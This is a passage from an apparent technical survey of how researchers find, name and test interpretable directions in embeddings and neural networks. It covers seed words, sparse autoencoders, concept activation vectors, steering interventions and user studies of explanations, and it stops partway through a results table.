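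Outliers made this worse. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others made up 48% of all top-ten entries, much as "fence" kept appearing in the lists of Ager and colleagues. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the furthest 10%. The annotators also contributed, since some reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into fifths along a neuron and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four, though that is still much more than the 0.06% or so expected if the collections had nothing in common. The words with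 the most such trends were mostly ordinary ones like "can" and "are", which are unlikely to be useful in an explanation.

A top-ten list from the Quora questions covers 0.006% of them. Derrac and Schockaert's method relies less on such a small sample, because it fits each word's boundary to all the items and takes the name from the word. But a reader who tries to work out what a direction like "vhs" means from the films at its far end is again relying on a small sample. It would be safer to look at films from across the ranking, and then ask someone who knows only the proposed name to predict the order of films they haven't seen.

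### Seed words

Many directions start from seed words, which a researcher picks to represent the two ends of a scale. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seeds from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text. They tested these seeds in embeddings trained on newspaper articles, Wikipedia and book reviews, and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of each collection.

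In one case study, researchers tested whether reviewers associate women with unpleasant things more in some genres than in others. They compared six published lists of female words with a vector for unpleasantness. In reviews of romances, all six gave similar results. In reviews of history and biography, the results varied widely, so a researcher's conclusion about the two genres would depend on which list they used.

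How researchers pair the words can also matter. An invented example places four words in a plane where the first coordinate is gender and the second is kinship.

| Word | Point |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) |
| woman | (2, 0) |
| uncle | (0, 5) |
| aunt | (2, 5) |

With the natural pairs, woman − man and aunt − uncle are both (2, 0), the gender direction. If the pairs are mixed up, woman − uncle is (2, −5) and aunt − man is (2, 5). A common method centres each pair and applies principal component analysis. For the mixed pairs, the main component is the vertical kinship direction, which accounts for 86% of the variance. Averaging the two mixed differences still gives (2, 0).

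Antoniak and Mimno found real effects of this kind. One component dominated for the usual gender pairs, but not once they were shuffled. For social class, shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more of the variance than the one from the intended pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest". Grand and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the differences, as does *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*.

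Choosing the words that define a direction remains a problem. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a direction meant to measure sweetness might represent yellowness instead if "banana" is its only sweet food.

Antoniak and Mimno's measure of coherence wouldn't detect this. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction and measures how far apart the two seed lists are on average, with a maximum of 1. Lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored only 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno also built artificial lists, each from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. One pair, "shop, restaurant, kitchen, cafe, store" and "sports, soccer, football, competitions, basketball", scored 1.000 after rounding. Randomly generated lists can easily be far apart, so a high score doesn't show that the direction is useful. A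 reproduction study, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), confirmed most of the original results.

Other checks look for seeds that don't belong. Lucy and colleagues, as described by Erk and Apidianaki, leave out each seed in turn, build the direction from the rest, and see whether the missing word falls towards its own end. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) simulate documents in which random words gradually replace the seeds, and measure how steeply the documents' similarity to the direction falls. If five such documents scored 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, the slope would be 0.15 per step. If they scored 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, it would be 0.012, and the seeds would be hardly better than random words.

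These tests measure whether seeds agree with each other, so a list of sweet foods that all happen to be yellow would pass. Exposing a consistent mistake like this requires outside evidence, such as the human ratings from the survey in Boutyline and Johnston's *Forging better axes* (2025), which is about evaluating and improving the reliability of such directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* uses those ratings. It also tried four prompts for obtaining each word's vector and found that they performed similarly, and it got similar results with Qwen and Llama models.

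### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds directions without seeds or labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of them. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts in which it is active.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across runs. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than a newer one. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way to break down a model's vectors, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

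A feature that doesn't recur across runs can still be meaningful. One run might divide horror films into old and new, another into gory and ghostly, and both divisions could be accurate. But it would be wrong to call either the model's own set of categories. Song and colleagues argued later in 2025 that researchers should make consistency a goal, and with suitable design choices they reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features that matched closely, not an average over all matches.

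Heap and colleagues tried the first kind of check in 2025, by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, automatic scoring rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond to one particular word and be easy to describe. Features from trained models can still have value, since some may be more abstract, but a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that a model has learned the features. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine comparison.

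*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about what recurs across models. It compares three models that Apple trained separately on data from wearable devices, two on pulse readings from a light sensor and one on movement. The pulse and movement models had almost nothing in common when compared coordinate by coordinate. But when the researchers fitted linear maps between the models, using data from people who were not in the training set, the best-matched directions correlated at about 0.99. The models therefore share much of their information, although their axes differ.

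A classifier trained on one model's directions kept more than 95% of its performance on another's. This percentage is a ratio of AUROC scores, for which chance is 0.5, so it overstates how well the method works. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 keeps 95% of the score but loses 13% of the margin over chance, and a property that neither model can detect would score 0.5 both times and keep 100%. Katuwal and colleagues included blood type as a negative control because they expected neither pulse nor movement to reveal it. The relevant measure for this control is the raw AUROC score, which should stay near 0.5.

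### Which checks the work on relative properties has run

An SVM has one best direction for a given set of points and labels, so Derrac and Schockaert would get the same directions if they reran the SVM. Repeating the work with different texts would be more informative, but they built all the spaces for each domain from a single body of text. They also did not compare the results for their words with results for shuffled labels.

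Alshaikh and colleagues ran the random-direction baseline, with discouraging results for films and place types. They also repeated their experiments with Doc2Vec, but two spaces can support equally good decision trees even if the "scary" direction orders the films differently in each.

Studies that start from a chosen property have run more of these checks. Erk and Apidianaki used both held-out words and shuffled ratings. Grand and colleagues tried five embeddings. For images, Sonthalia and colleagues ran nearly all of the checks, using held-out pictures, untrained models, seven image models and, for some attributes, a second image collection. Their checks gave reason to doubt the name of the aesthetics direction.

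Kumar and colleagues evaluated their method with 12 models on datasets not used in training. Models with similar accuracy can still order many pairs differently. On the taste data, two of the models ordered 72.6% and 69.9% of pairs correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the two models would order only 59% of pairs the same way. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the true figure should be higher, but it would have to be measured.

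### A sound test for "scary"

The film data would be good for running all of these checks together. About 14,000 of the 15,000 films remain after removing the duplicates that Ager and colleagues found. A researcher could hold out a fifth of them, around 2,800, and use only the rest to fit the boundaries, choose the words and form the clusters. The researcher could also place each film using half of its reviews and take the word labels from the other half, so that the same sentence can't influence both.

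For the shuffled-label test, the researcher would next swap whole sets of word labels between films with similar amounts of text, rerun the procedure, and record the highest held-out kappa that any word achieves. After 1,000 repetitions, a word would pass if its kappa with the real labels beat the highest shuffled score in at least 95% of them. The test uses the highest score because there are 22,903 candidate words. If all of them were meaningless, a threshold that only 1% of meaningless words could pass would still let through about 229.

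For the second corpus, the researcher could separate the reviews by website. A space built from Amazon reviews would have different axes from one built from IMDb reviews, so comparing the two "scary" vectors directly would be meaningless. The researcher can instead compare how the two vectors rank the same held-out films. The IMDb ranking for "scary" should match the Amazon ranking for "scary", and more closely than it matches the Amazon rankings for "violent" or "gothic". If it matches all three equally well, the direction is stable but its name is too specific.

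The last step is to repeat the comparison in an embedding made by another method, such as Doc2Vec. Testing only a second corpus would miss some errors caused by the first method. If MDS puts an outlier like "fence" near the top of the "spooky" direction, it may well do so again with a new set of photographs.

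## Intervention tests on trained models

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain a property such as scariness, but not that the model's output depends on it. A researcher can test for that dependence by changing a vector, running the rest of the model on it, and comparing the new output with the old one.

The two experiments can give different answers. The network that Saurez and colleagues trained on division used information that a linear probe could not read. A probe can also read information that a model does not use. In the earlier film example, where x₁ is scariness plus age and x₂ is age alone, a probe with weights (1, −1) recovers scariness perfectly, but if a classifier's score is x₂, a film's scariness does not affect the score.

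Rule classifiers don't need such tests, so the evidence on interventions comes from neural networks for images and text.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced one of the best-known tests. To test whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" class, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record the network's internal vectors for both at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. The unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". These steps resemble Derrac and Schockaert's method, with example pictures in place of words in reviews.

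The next step brings in the rest of the network. Let h(x) be the score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's vector x, and v the concept activation vector. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

is the rate at which the score changes as x starts to move along v. The concept's score for the class, known as its TCAV score, is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

For example, suppose the layer has two coordinates, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h(x) = 3x₁ − x₂². The gradient is (3, −2x₂), so S(x) = 1.8 − 1.6x₂.

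| Zebra picture | x₂ | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | −1.4 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Picture C counts as much as picture A, although C's derivative is only a ninth as large. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against such tools, uses a version that averages the derivatives instead, which gives 0.4 here.

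A derivative also gives only the rate of change at the start of a movement. Moving picture A five units along v adds (3, 4) to its vector and changes its score by 9 − 16 = −7, even though the derivative at A is positive. RCAV, a later method from Pfau and colleagues, takes a step of a chosen size and compares the class probability before and after.

Any set of pictures produces a boundary and therefore a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

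The method also revealed undesirable associations, such as one between the concept "female" and the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a kind of aneurysm typical of more advanced cases had a high score for the mild grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and this association is a plausible cause of those errors.

The most convincing check compared TCAV scores with another measure of what networks relied on. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, and tested them on pictures without captions. The more a network relied on the picture rather than the caption, the better it should do on this test. For cabs, accuracy and the picture concept's TCAV score were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The published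 comparison covers only two classes, but accuracy doesn't depend on the concept vectors.

A serious weakness is that a normal is the direction for measuring a concept, not for changing it. In the film example, the concept activation vector for "scary" is (1, −1)/√2. For the classifier whose score is x₂, the derivative along this vector is −0.71 for every film, so the TCAV score is 0. A film that becomes scarier without changing in age moves along (1, 0), which leaves its classifier score unchanged, but the TCAV score appears to be the strongest possible evidence that scariness counts against a film. Retraining the vector against new random films wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the vector would be much the same and the TCAV score would be 0 each time. Doumanoglou and colleagues credit Pahde and colleagues with pointing out this problem in 2024 and using the difference between group averages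 instead.

Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can test it. If a network relies on a watermark, tests for stripes, colours and faces may all give sensible results while the watermark goes unnoticed.

### Finding attributes by their effect

Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, reverse the order. Their system, StylEx, first searches for image changes that alter a classifier's output. People then look at the changes and name them.

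StylEx makes the changes with a StyleGAN2 generator, a type of network that produces realistic images. A long list of numbers called style coordinates controls how each image looks. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls one visible attribute, such as the shape of the eyes.

A generator that learns only from images may leave out details that matter to the classifier. Lang and colleagues therefore include the classifier in the training. An encoder turns an image x into a vector, and the generator uses this vector and the classifier's output C(x) to produce a copy x′. Training penalises differences between x and x′ and between C(x) and C(x′). When the researchers left the classifier out, the generator's copies of diseased retinas all came out as healthy.

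To explain the class "cat", the program starts with images that the classifier doesn't put in that class. It moves each coordinate up and down in each image, records the change in the cat score, and selects the coordinate with the largest average effect. It then sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

Suppose larger pupils raise the cat score of three dog pictures by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and pointed ears raise it by 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. The averages are 0.60 and 0.43, so the program selects pupils first. It then sets aside the first two pictures, because pupils raised their scores by more than the threshold of 0.5, and selects ears next, because they raise the third picture's score by 1.0.

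The main test measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on 1,000 images. For comparison, Lang and colleagues ran the same search on an ordinary generator. They also selected that generator's coordinates by how much their values differed between the classes.

| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, selected by effect | Ordinary generator, selected by class difference |
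|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns use the same kind of generator and differ only in how the program selects coordinates. A method that selects coordinates by their effect on the classifier's decision should do better on a test of that effect, but the gap for faces is still notable. The coordinates that differ most between young and old faces are mostly not the ones that change the decision. For cats and dogs, ten attributes were too few because the animals differ in so many ways, and it took 40 to flip the decision for 94% of the images.

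Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick which of two others showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx, depending on the classifier, and 65% to 91% of the time with coordinates selected by class difference.

A different group described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions all had at least one word in common. With the other selection method, this was true of fewer than half of the attributes.

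People can therefore see and name these changes, and the changes alter the classifier's decision. But people name only what they notice. If the generator adds glasses and also slightly roughens the skin, everyone may write "glasses" while the classifier responds to the skin. Testing the classifier on photographs of the same people with and without glasses would help settle this. Lang and colleagues also stress that the results describe how the classifier decides, which may reflect biases in its training, and not what makes a person look old.

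### Paired directions in vision networks

Changing the image avoids having to choose a direction inside the network, but requires a good image generator. Doumanoglou and colleagues work inside the network and learn two vectors for each concept: weights w for detecting it in the activations and a vector s for adding it to them.

A numerical example shows why both are necessary. In the film space, w = (1, −1) and s = (1, 0). A film at (9, 3) has a scariness of 6, and a researcher wants to reduce it to 2. Moving the film along s takes it to (5, 3), which leaves its age at 3. Moving it along w to (7, 5) also reduces its scariness to 2 but raises its age to 5. A change in the classifier's output after the move along w would be hard to interpret, because both scariness and age changed.

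The method uses unlabelled images and a trained network's vectors for small patches of each image. It learns a set of detectors, each of which gives a patch with vector x the value σ(w · x − b), where b is a threshold and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training favours detectors for which each patch clearly activates only a few. Further penalties prevent a detector from activating on almost every patch or almost none.

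The researchers estimate s with Haufe's formula, which turns weights into a pattern, but apply it only to patches that the detector accepts. Patches that contain a car rarely contain a tree, so a pattern computed from all patches would partly describe the absence of trees. In an artificial dataset with three known concepts, the restricted formula recovered the true vectors, while the unrestricted one was less reliable.

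So far nothing links the directions to the network's decisions. To make that link, Doumanoglou and colleagues move every patch in an image to a point on the decision boundaries of all the detectors. They then train the directions so that the network's prediction for the altered image is as uncertain as possible. They reason that if the network still recognised a kitchen after every concept had become ambiguous, the detectors would have missed something it uses.

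One version of the method lets the patches move only along the writing vectors. With this restriction, the number of directions with a significant effect on at least one class rose from 370 to 1,353 out of 1,792 in a network that recognises actions, and from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 in an EfficientNet model. In a network that recognises scenes, the number barely changed, from 291 to 304 out of 448.

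Without known answers, it is hard to check whether w and s belong together. The researchers altered the pixels of images to strengthen whatever a detector responds to, and recorded the direction in which the internal vectors moved. In two networks, about 90% of the writing vectors had a cosine above 0.7 with that direction, which is far closer than expected by chance in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

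Directions that are easy to name do not necessarily affect the output most. The table compares the method with principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Each cell gives the precision of the detectors (the share of accepted patches that contain the named concept), then the average influence on the network's classes, measured with RCAV.

| Network | PCA | NMF | Paired directions |
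|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 0.25 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.61 |
| ResNet50, actions | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.84 |
| EfficientNet, objects | 0.28 / 0.95 | not applicable | 0.74 / 0.94 |
| Inception-v3, objects | 0.28 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| VGG16, objects | 0.28 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.90 |

In four of the five networks, the paired directions were the easiest to name and had slightly less influence than the others. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects many classes, while a purer one affects only a few. The influence measure uses only the sign of each change, so a tiny but consistent effect counts as much as a large one.

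### Correcting an error

In the clearest demonstration, the researchers planted a fault in a small network. They trained it to recognise pictures of chess bishops, knights and rooks, and stamped the word "rook" on half the rook pictures in the training set. On test pictures without the stamp, the network was right 93% of the time. When they stamped every test picture, it called them all rooks and accuracy fell to 34%.

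The method then learned six directions from the training images, without any information about the stamp. One detector found the stamped areas accurately, and its writing vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the writing vector computed from the known labels. Whenever this detector responded, the researchers subtracted enough of its writing vector to bring the patch to the average level of unstamped patches, without retraining the network.

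| Test pictures | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stamp | 93% | 92% |
| With the stamp | 34% | 65% |

For comparison, they subtracted random vectors in ten trials. Nine made no difference and one raised accuracy by 15 points. Subtracting the reading weights w instead of s also made no difference. As the film example would suggest, the direction that detected the stamp was useless for removing it.

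The correction was only partial, since the model still classified 30% of stamped bishops as rooks. The test set contained only about 63 pictures, so the gain of 31 points is about 20 pictures. The researchers also identify the number of directions as the most important setting to tune, and report success with six. Someone who didn't know about the stamp would have more trouble telling which number worked.

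### Concept layers

Named concepts can also be part of a model's own computation. Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of named concepts and then decide using only those, but they usually require labelled examples of each concept and large changes to the model. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) instead inserts layers of named concepts into an existing language model. An algorithm chooses the concepts, either for one task or for general use, by searching an ontology (a hierarchy of concepts). In a proof of concept, users adjust the model's behaviour while it runs, for example to reduce a bias.

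Earlier work shows how to express a vector in named concepts without new training. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) embeds the names of Wikipedia categories with the same model that embeds the text. Each concept's score is the cosine between its vector and the text's vector. For a sentence about the search for life on Mars, the highest-scoring concept was "life in space". The algorithm starts with 37 broad categories and divides those most relevant to the texts into narrower ones.

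Classifiers trained on these scores agreed with classifiers trained on the original vectors on 61% to 96% of documents, depending on the dataset. Simhi and Markovitch point out that this agreement can't validate the names, because the classifiers would agree on every document even if someone labeled each original dimension with a random English word.

They therefore showed three graduate students only the top three concepts for each document and asked which of two classes it belonged to. The classifier trained on the original vectors had been right about roughly half of these documents, so a student who always identified the true class would agree with it only about half the time. The students' majority answer agreed with the classifier on 85% of news articles in one dataset and 80% in another, so the concepts reflected some of its mistakes as well as its successes. On the other two datasets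 agreement was 65%, or 13 of 20 documents, which guessing would reach or exceed about 13% of the time.

These experiments test how well the concepts describe the embedding without changing any concept. A concept layer makes such changes easy because later layers use its output. But inserting the layer creates a new model, and explanations of that model may not apply to the original, even if both give the same answers.

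### Directions for a language model's own judgements

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, leave the model as it is and obtain directions by asking it questions. They put the same question Q, such as whether an object can be found in the desert, before every input p. The feature they study is the change this causes in the model's last internal vector:

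m(Q followed by p) − m(p)

The model also answers each question with yes or no. To get a direction, the researchers average the changes for inputs where the model answers "yes" and subtract the average for inputs where it answers "no". Nobody has to label the inputs, and the direction reflects the model's answers even where they are wrong.

The tests of the directions used 12 objects unrelated to the questions, such as a piano. Adding the direction for "found in the desert" changed the answer from no to yes for 11 of the 12 objects in both Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A direction for the ocean worked about as well, as did one for a question about a person called Bob who rode a desert animal in Egypt.

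In Llama, steering flipped 11 objects only when the added vector was as long as the model's own internal vector. In Gemma, three tenths of that length was enough, and at full length the Bob direction flipped only five. When the models wrote freely about neutral objects, steering produced at most two extra mentions of the concept in 12 answers.

A direction for detecting prompt injection (text that tries to slip instructions into a model's input) flipped none of the 12 objects. The change caused by the prompt-injection question was also the hardest to reproduce with a single direction. Adding the average change removed 3% to 10% of the difference between the vectors with and without the question, compared with 17% to 41% for the other questions.

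The desert direction is the model's average activation for "yes" minus its average activation for "no", taken just before it answers. Adding the direction may therefore partly push the model to say "yes" to any question. The prompt-injection direction also came from yes-or-no answers, so its failure counts against the simplest version of this idea. Adding the desert direction while asking about the ocean would be a sharper control. If the model then placed the piano in the ocean, the direction would have little to do with deserts. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions "do not identify the internal mechanism that computes the verdict".

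Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of ready-made directions for such experiments, but simpler methods often change behaviour more effectively. Wu and colleagues compared the methods in 2025 in a benchmark called AxBench, which measures how well a method makes Gemma models write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, and using the difference between the average vectors of texts with and without the concept also worked better than using autoencoder features.

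Shafran and colleagues also found that their region centres steered better than autoencoder features in most settings, and that on average 75% of the features active in a given context were not directly interpretable from that context. Poor steering means that a plausible name is a weak guide to what a feature will do. It doesn't prove that the feature plays no part in the model, since the researcher may have picked the wrong feature or strength.

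### From changing a decision to explaining it

Even a successful intervention may exploit something that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier keeps a film off a children's list if its score

h(x) = x₁ + 2 · max(0, x₂ − 10)

is above 4, and x₂ lies between 0 and 5 for every real film. A film at (1, 3) has a score of 1, so it stays on the list. Adding 10 to x₂ raises the score to 7 and removes the film. The intervention works, but no real film reaches the point where x₂ matters, so x₂ explains none of the classifier's actual decisions.

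Ablation would reveal this. It removes a direction's information instead of adding more, for example by setting x₂ to its average value in every film. In this example, doing so would leave every score unchanged.

The same issue arises when the score is a simple weighted sum. Doumanoglou and colleagues calculate a concept's contribution to an image's score as roughly

(c · s) × (v − v₀)

where c contains the weights for the class, s is the concept's writing vector, v is the amount of the concept in the image, and v₀ is the amount in an ambiguous reference image. Steering measures only c · s. If v is nearly the same in all real images, the concept can't explain why the network classifies them differently, however large c · s is.

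For example, the network recognised a baseball field in one picture, and the largest contributions came from the presence of "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and the absence of "train" and "forest road". The result for "train" is doubtful, because its contribution changed sign when the researchers corrected for imperfectly learned directions.

Ablation can also miss a direction that has a backup. Suppose a classifier excludes a film if its score for either violence or blood is above 4. A film that scores 6 on both stays excluded when a researcher lowers only one of the scores to 1, so each ablation suggests that the property doesn't matter. If the researcher lowers both, the classifier no longer excludes the film. Researchers therefore need to test related directions together as well as one at a time.

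The result also depends on the replacement value. If scores for real films run from 8 to 12, setting one to zero creates a vector unlike any the model was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. A value copied from another real film is less likely to cause this problem, though it may still be unusual in combination with the film's other properties.

If a classifier selects films for a children's list, a researcher could move each excluded film's embedding along the writing vector for "scary" until it matches the scariness of a permitted film. If scariness explains the exclusions, the classifier should then accept many of these films. It should accept far fewer after moves of the same length along random directions, or along the direction for "violent" with the component it shares with "scary" removed.

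The researcher should then check whether the classifier excludes scarier films more often among unaltered films of similar age, violence and genre. If it doesn't, changing "scary" may still be a way to control the classifier, but the word doesn't explain the list.

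## User studies of explanations

Even if an intervention has shown that scariness keeps a film off a children's list, telling parents this may not help them use the list better. People may like an explanation without learning anything from it. They may also learn to predict a program's decisions without noticing which ones are wrong. Most experiments measure only some of these effects, and success on one poorly predicts success on the others.

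### Judging a conclusion from its reason

Derrac and Schockaert tested whether reasons help people tell which classifications to believe. Participants on a crowdsourcing platform saw a conclusion about an unnamed place type, X, and a reason for it. For example, the betweenness classifier's reason for placing X in "Parks & Outdoor places" was that X is "somewhat between a paintball field and a ski area". Reasons from the nearest-neighbour classifier named one or two places that X was similar to.

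Each classifier produced 391 statements, one for every place type from Foursquare, and at least five people judged each statement. They could answer that they were confident in the conclusion, that it was more or less plausible, that the reason didn't support it, or that they didn't know. A statement's score was the share of confident answers, excluding "don't know" answers.

Derrac and Schockaert then checked whether high-scoring decisions were more often correct. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 places right, and 42 of the 50 decisions that score above some cut-off are correct. Keeping only those 50 raises precision from 70% to 84% but loses 28 correct decisions. The real results showed this pattern for all three kinds of reason, so people tended to be more confident in decisions that were correct.

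Reasons that named two similar places helped more than reasons that named one, although the decisions were the same. They also helped slightly more than betweenness reasons, perhaps because the betweenness classifier sometimes relies on places that are not similar to X. Derrac and Schockaert report no significance tests for these differences.

A second place probably helps because it adds information. If the two places belong to different categories, the reader has grounds for doubt. But a program could detect the same disagreement and display a lower confidence score. The experiment had no group that saw such a score, so it can't show that reasons in words work better than a number.

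Hiding the place type isolates the effect of the reason but also removes knowledge that users would normally have. For example, the nearest-neighbour method put "bike shop" under "Travel & Transport" because it was similar to "bike rental". A user who knows that X is a bike shop would probably spot the mistake, but "X is similar to a bike rental" alone gives little reason to object.

Good reasons also don't always lead to correct answers, because the categories are partly arbitrary. Foursquare lists legal services under "Shops & Services". The betweenness classifier chose this category on the odd grounds that legal services lie between a dojo and financial services. Nearest neighbour chose the more sensible-sounding "Professional & Other places" because of a similarity to tech startups, and this counted as an error. In a separate test with ten OpenCYC categories, individual people matched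 the official answer 67.5% of the time, about the same as the betweenness classifier's 67.1%. The test deliberately included the classifiers' mistakes, so it was harder than a random sample.

No participant saw a rule of the form "more X than", so the experiment provides no direct evidence about explanations that use named directions.

### Tags as reasons and as requests

The closest evidence on named properties comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) introduced explanations such as "*Fargo* is very quirky, and you like quirky films". The program infers that someone likes quirky films from their ratings of films tagged "quirky". It rates *Fargo* as quirkier the more that people who like quirky films also like *Fargo*. This measures the tastes of the film's audience, which may differ from how quirky the film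 is.

Every participant saw four versions of the display, which differed in how they sorted the tags and in whether they showed the tag's relevance to the film, the user's liking for the tag, or both. Vig (2010), in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, reports that over 80% of participants agreed that the best version helped them understand the recommendation, decide whether they would like the film and judge whether it suited their mood. When participants had already seen the film, over 80% also called the explanation good. Participants preferred subjective tags such as "funny" and "poignant" to factual ones. This preference is encouraging for Derrac and Schockaert, whose method is meant to find such subjective qualities.

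All these figures are people's own opinions. A person can feel they understand a recommendation and be wrong about how the program made it. Bilgic and Mooney had used a stricter test in 2005, asking people to rate a book from the explanation alone and again after learning more about it. Charts of similar users' ratings led people to overestimate the book, while keywords from its description gave a more accurate impression. Gedikli, Ge and Jannach (2011) also measured more than acceptance, and found that tag clouds could make explanations more efficient and effective.

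MovieLens also had a feature called Movie Tuner that let users make comparative requests. Someone looking at *Pulp Fiction* could ask for a similar film with more action or less violence. To place films on these scales, the researchers collected users' ratings, from 1 to 5, of over 50,000 film-tag pairs and trained a model to predict the rest. Its average error was 0.85 points, about a fifth of the scale, so it could easily misorder two films with similar amounts of action. Movie Tuner therefore looked for films that differed clearly from the starting film on the chosen tag but were otherwise similar to it.

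In the first three weeks, 1,600 people viewed Movie Tuner, and 700 of them made a total of 7,000 requests. The full trial lasted seven weeks and had 2,531 users. People evidently find "like this, but with more action" a natural way to ask for a film. Derrac and Schockaert hoped that their directions would allow such requests in domains where nobody has collected tags. But counts of requests measure only how much people use comparisons to steer a search, not whether comparisons help them understand a decision.

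### How many concepts people can handle

An explanation may need more properties than people can keep track of. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 125 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes and had to work out which of four classes an image model had chosen for each. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, such as "bed", and ticked those they could see in each photograph. A program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each class. A fourth group instead saw ten example pictures for each class.

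| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the explanations conveyed some information. But the concepts had little or no advantage over the examples. With about 31 people per group and large differences between individuals, a gap of three to five points could easily be due to chance.

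The researchers chose only images for which the correct concepts lead to the model's class. Participants in the concept groups ticked the concepts they thought were present, and the class that scored highest given those ticks was recorded as their answer. Every error in these groups therefore came from misjudging which concepts were present. Similarly, a rule about scariness helps readers make predictions only if they can judge how scary a film is and agree with the ranking.

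When participants could choose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64. Derrac and Schockaert's rules may require 25 comparisons, which is within the range people accept, but people's recognition of concepts had already dropped at a smaller number. A single rule would be much easier to check because it has at most five comparisons.

### Predicting a model and catching its errors

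Good concepts can help people predict a model's output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a study in which people inferred a text classifier's decisions from concepts that a program had found without labels. They were right 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for an older concept method. However, a concept such as "football" would almost reveal the class "sport", so a reader can predict the decision without learning when the classifier goes wrong.

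Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied errors directly, in two experiments with 705 people in total. Participants classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows as one of two kinds. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts, such as "striped chest", the model had detected, and a fourth could also change those concepts and see how the answer changed. The model was wrong about two of the ten items.

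| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
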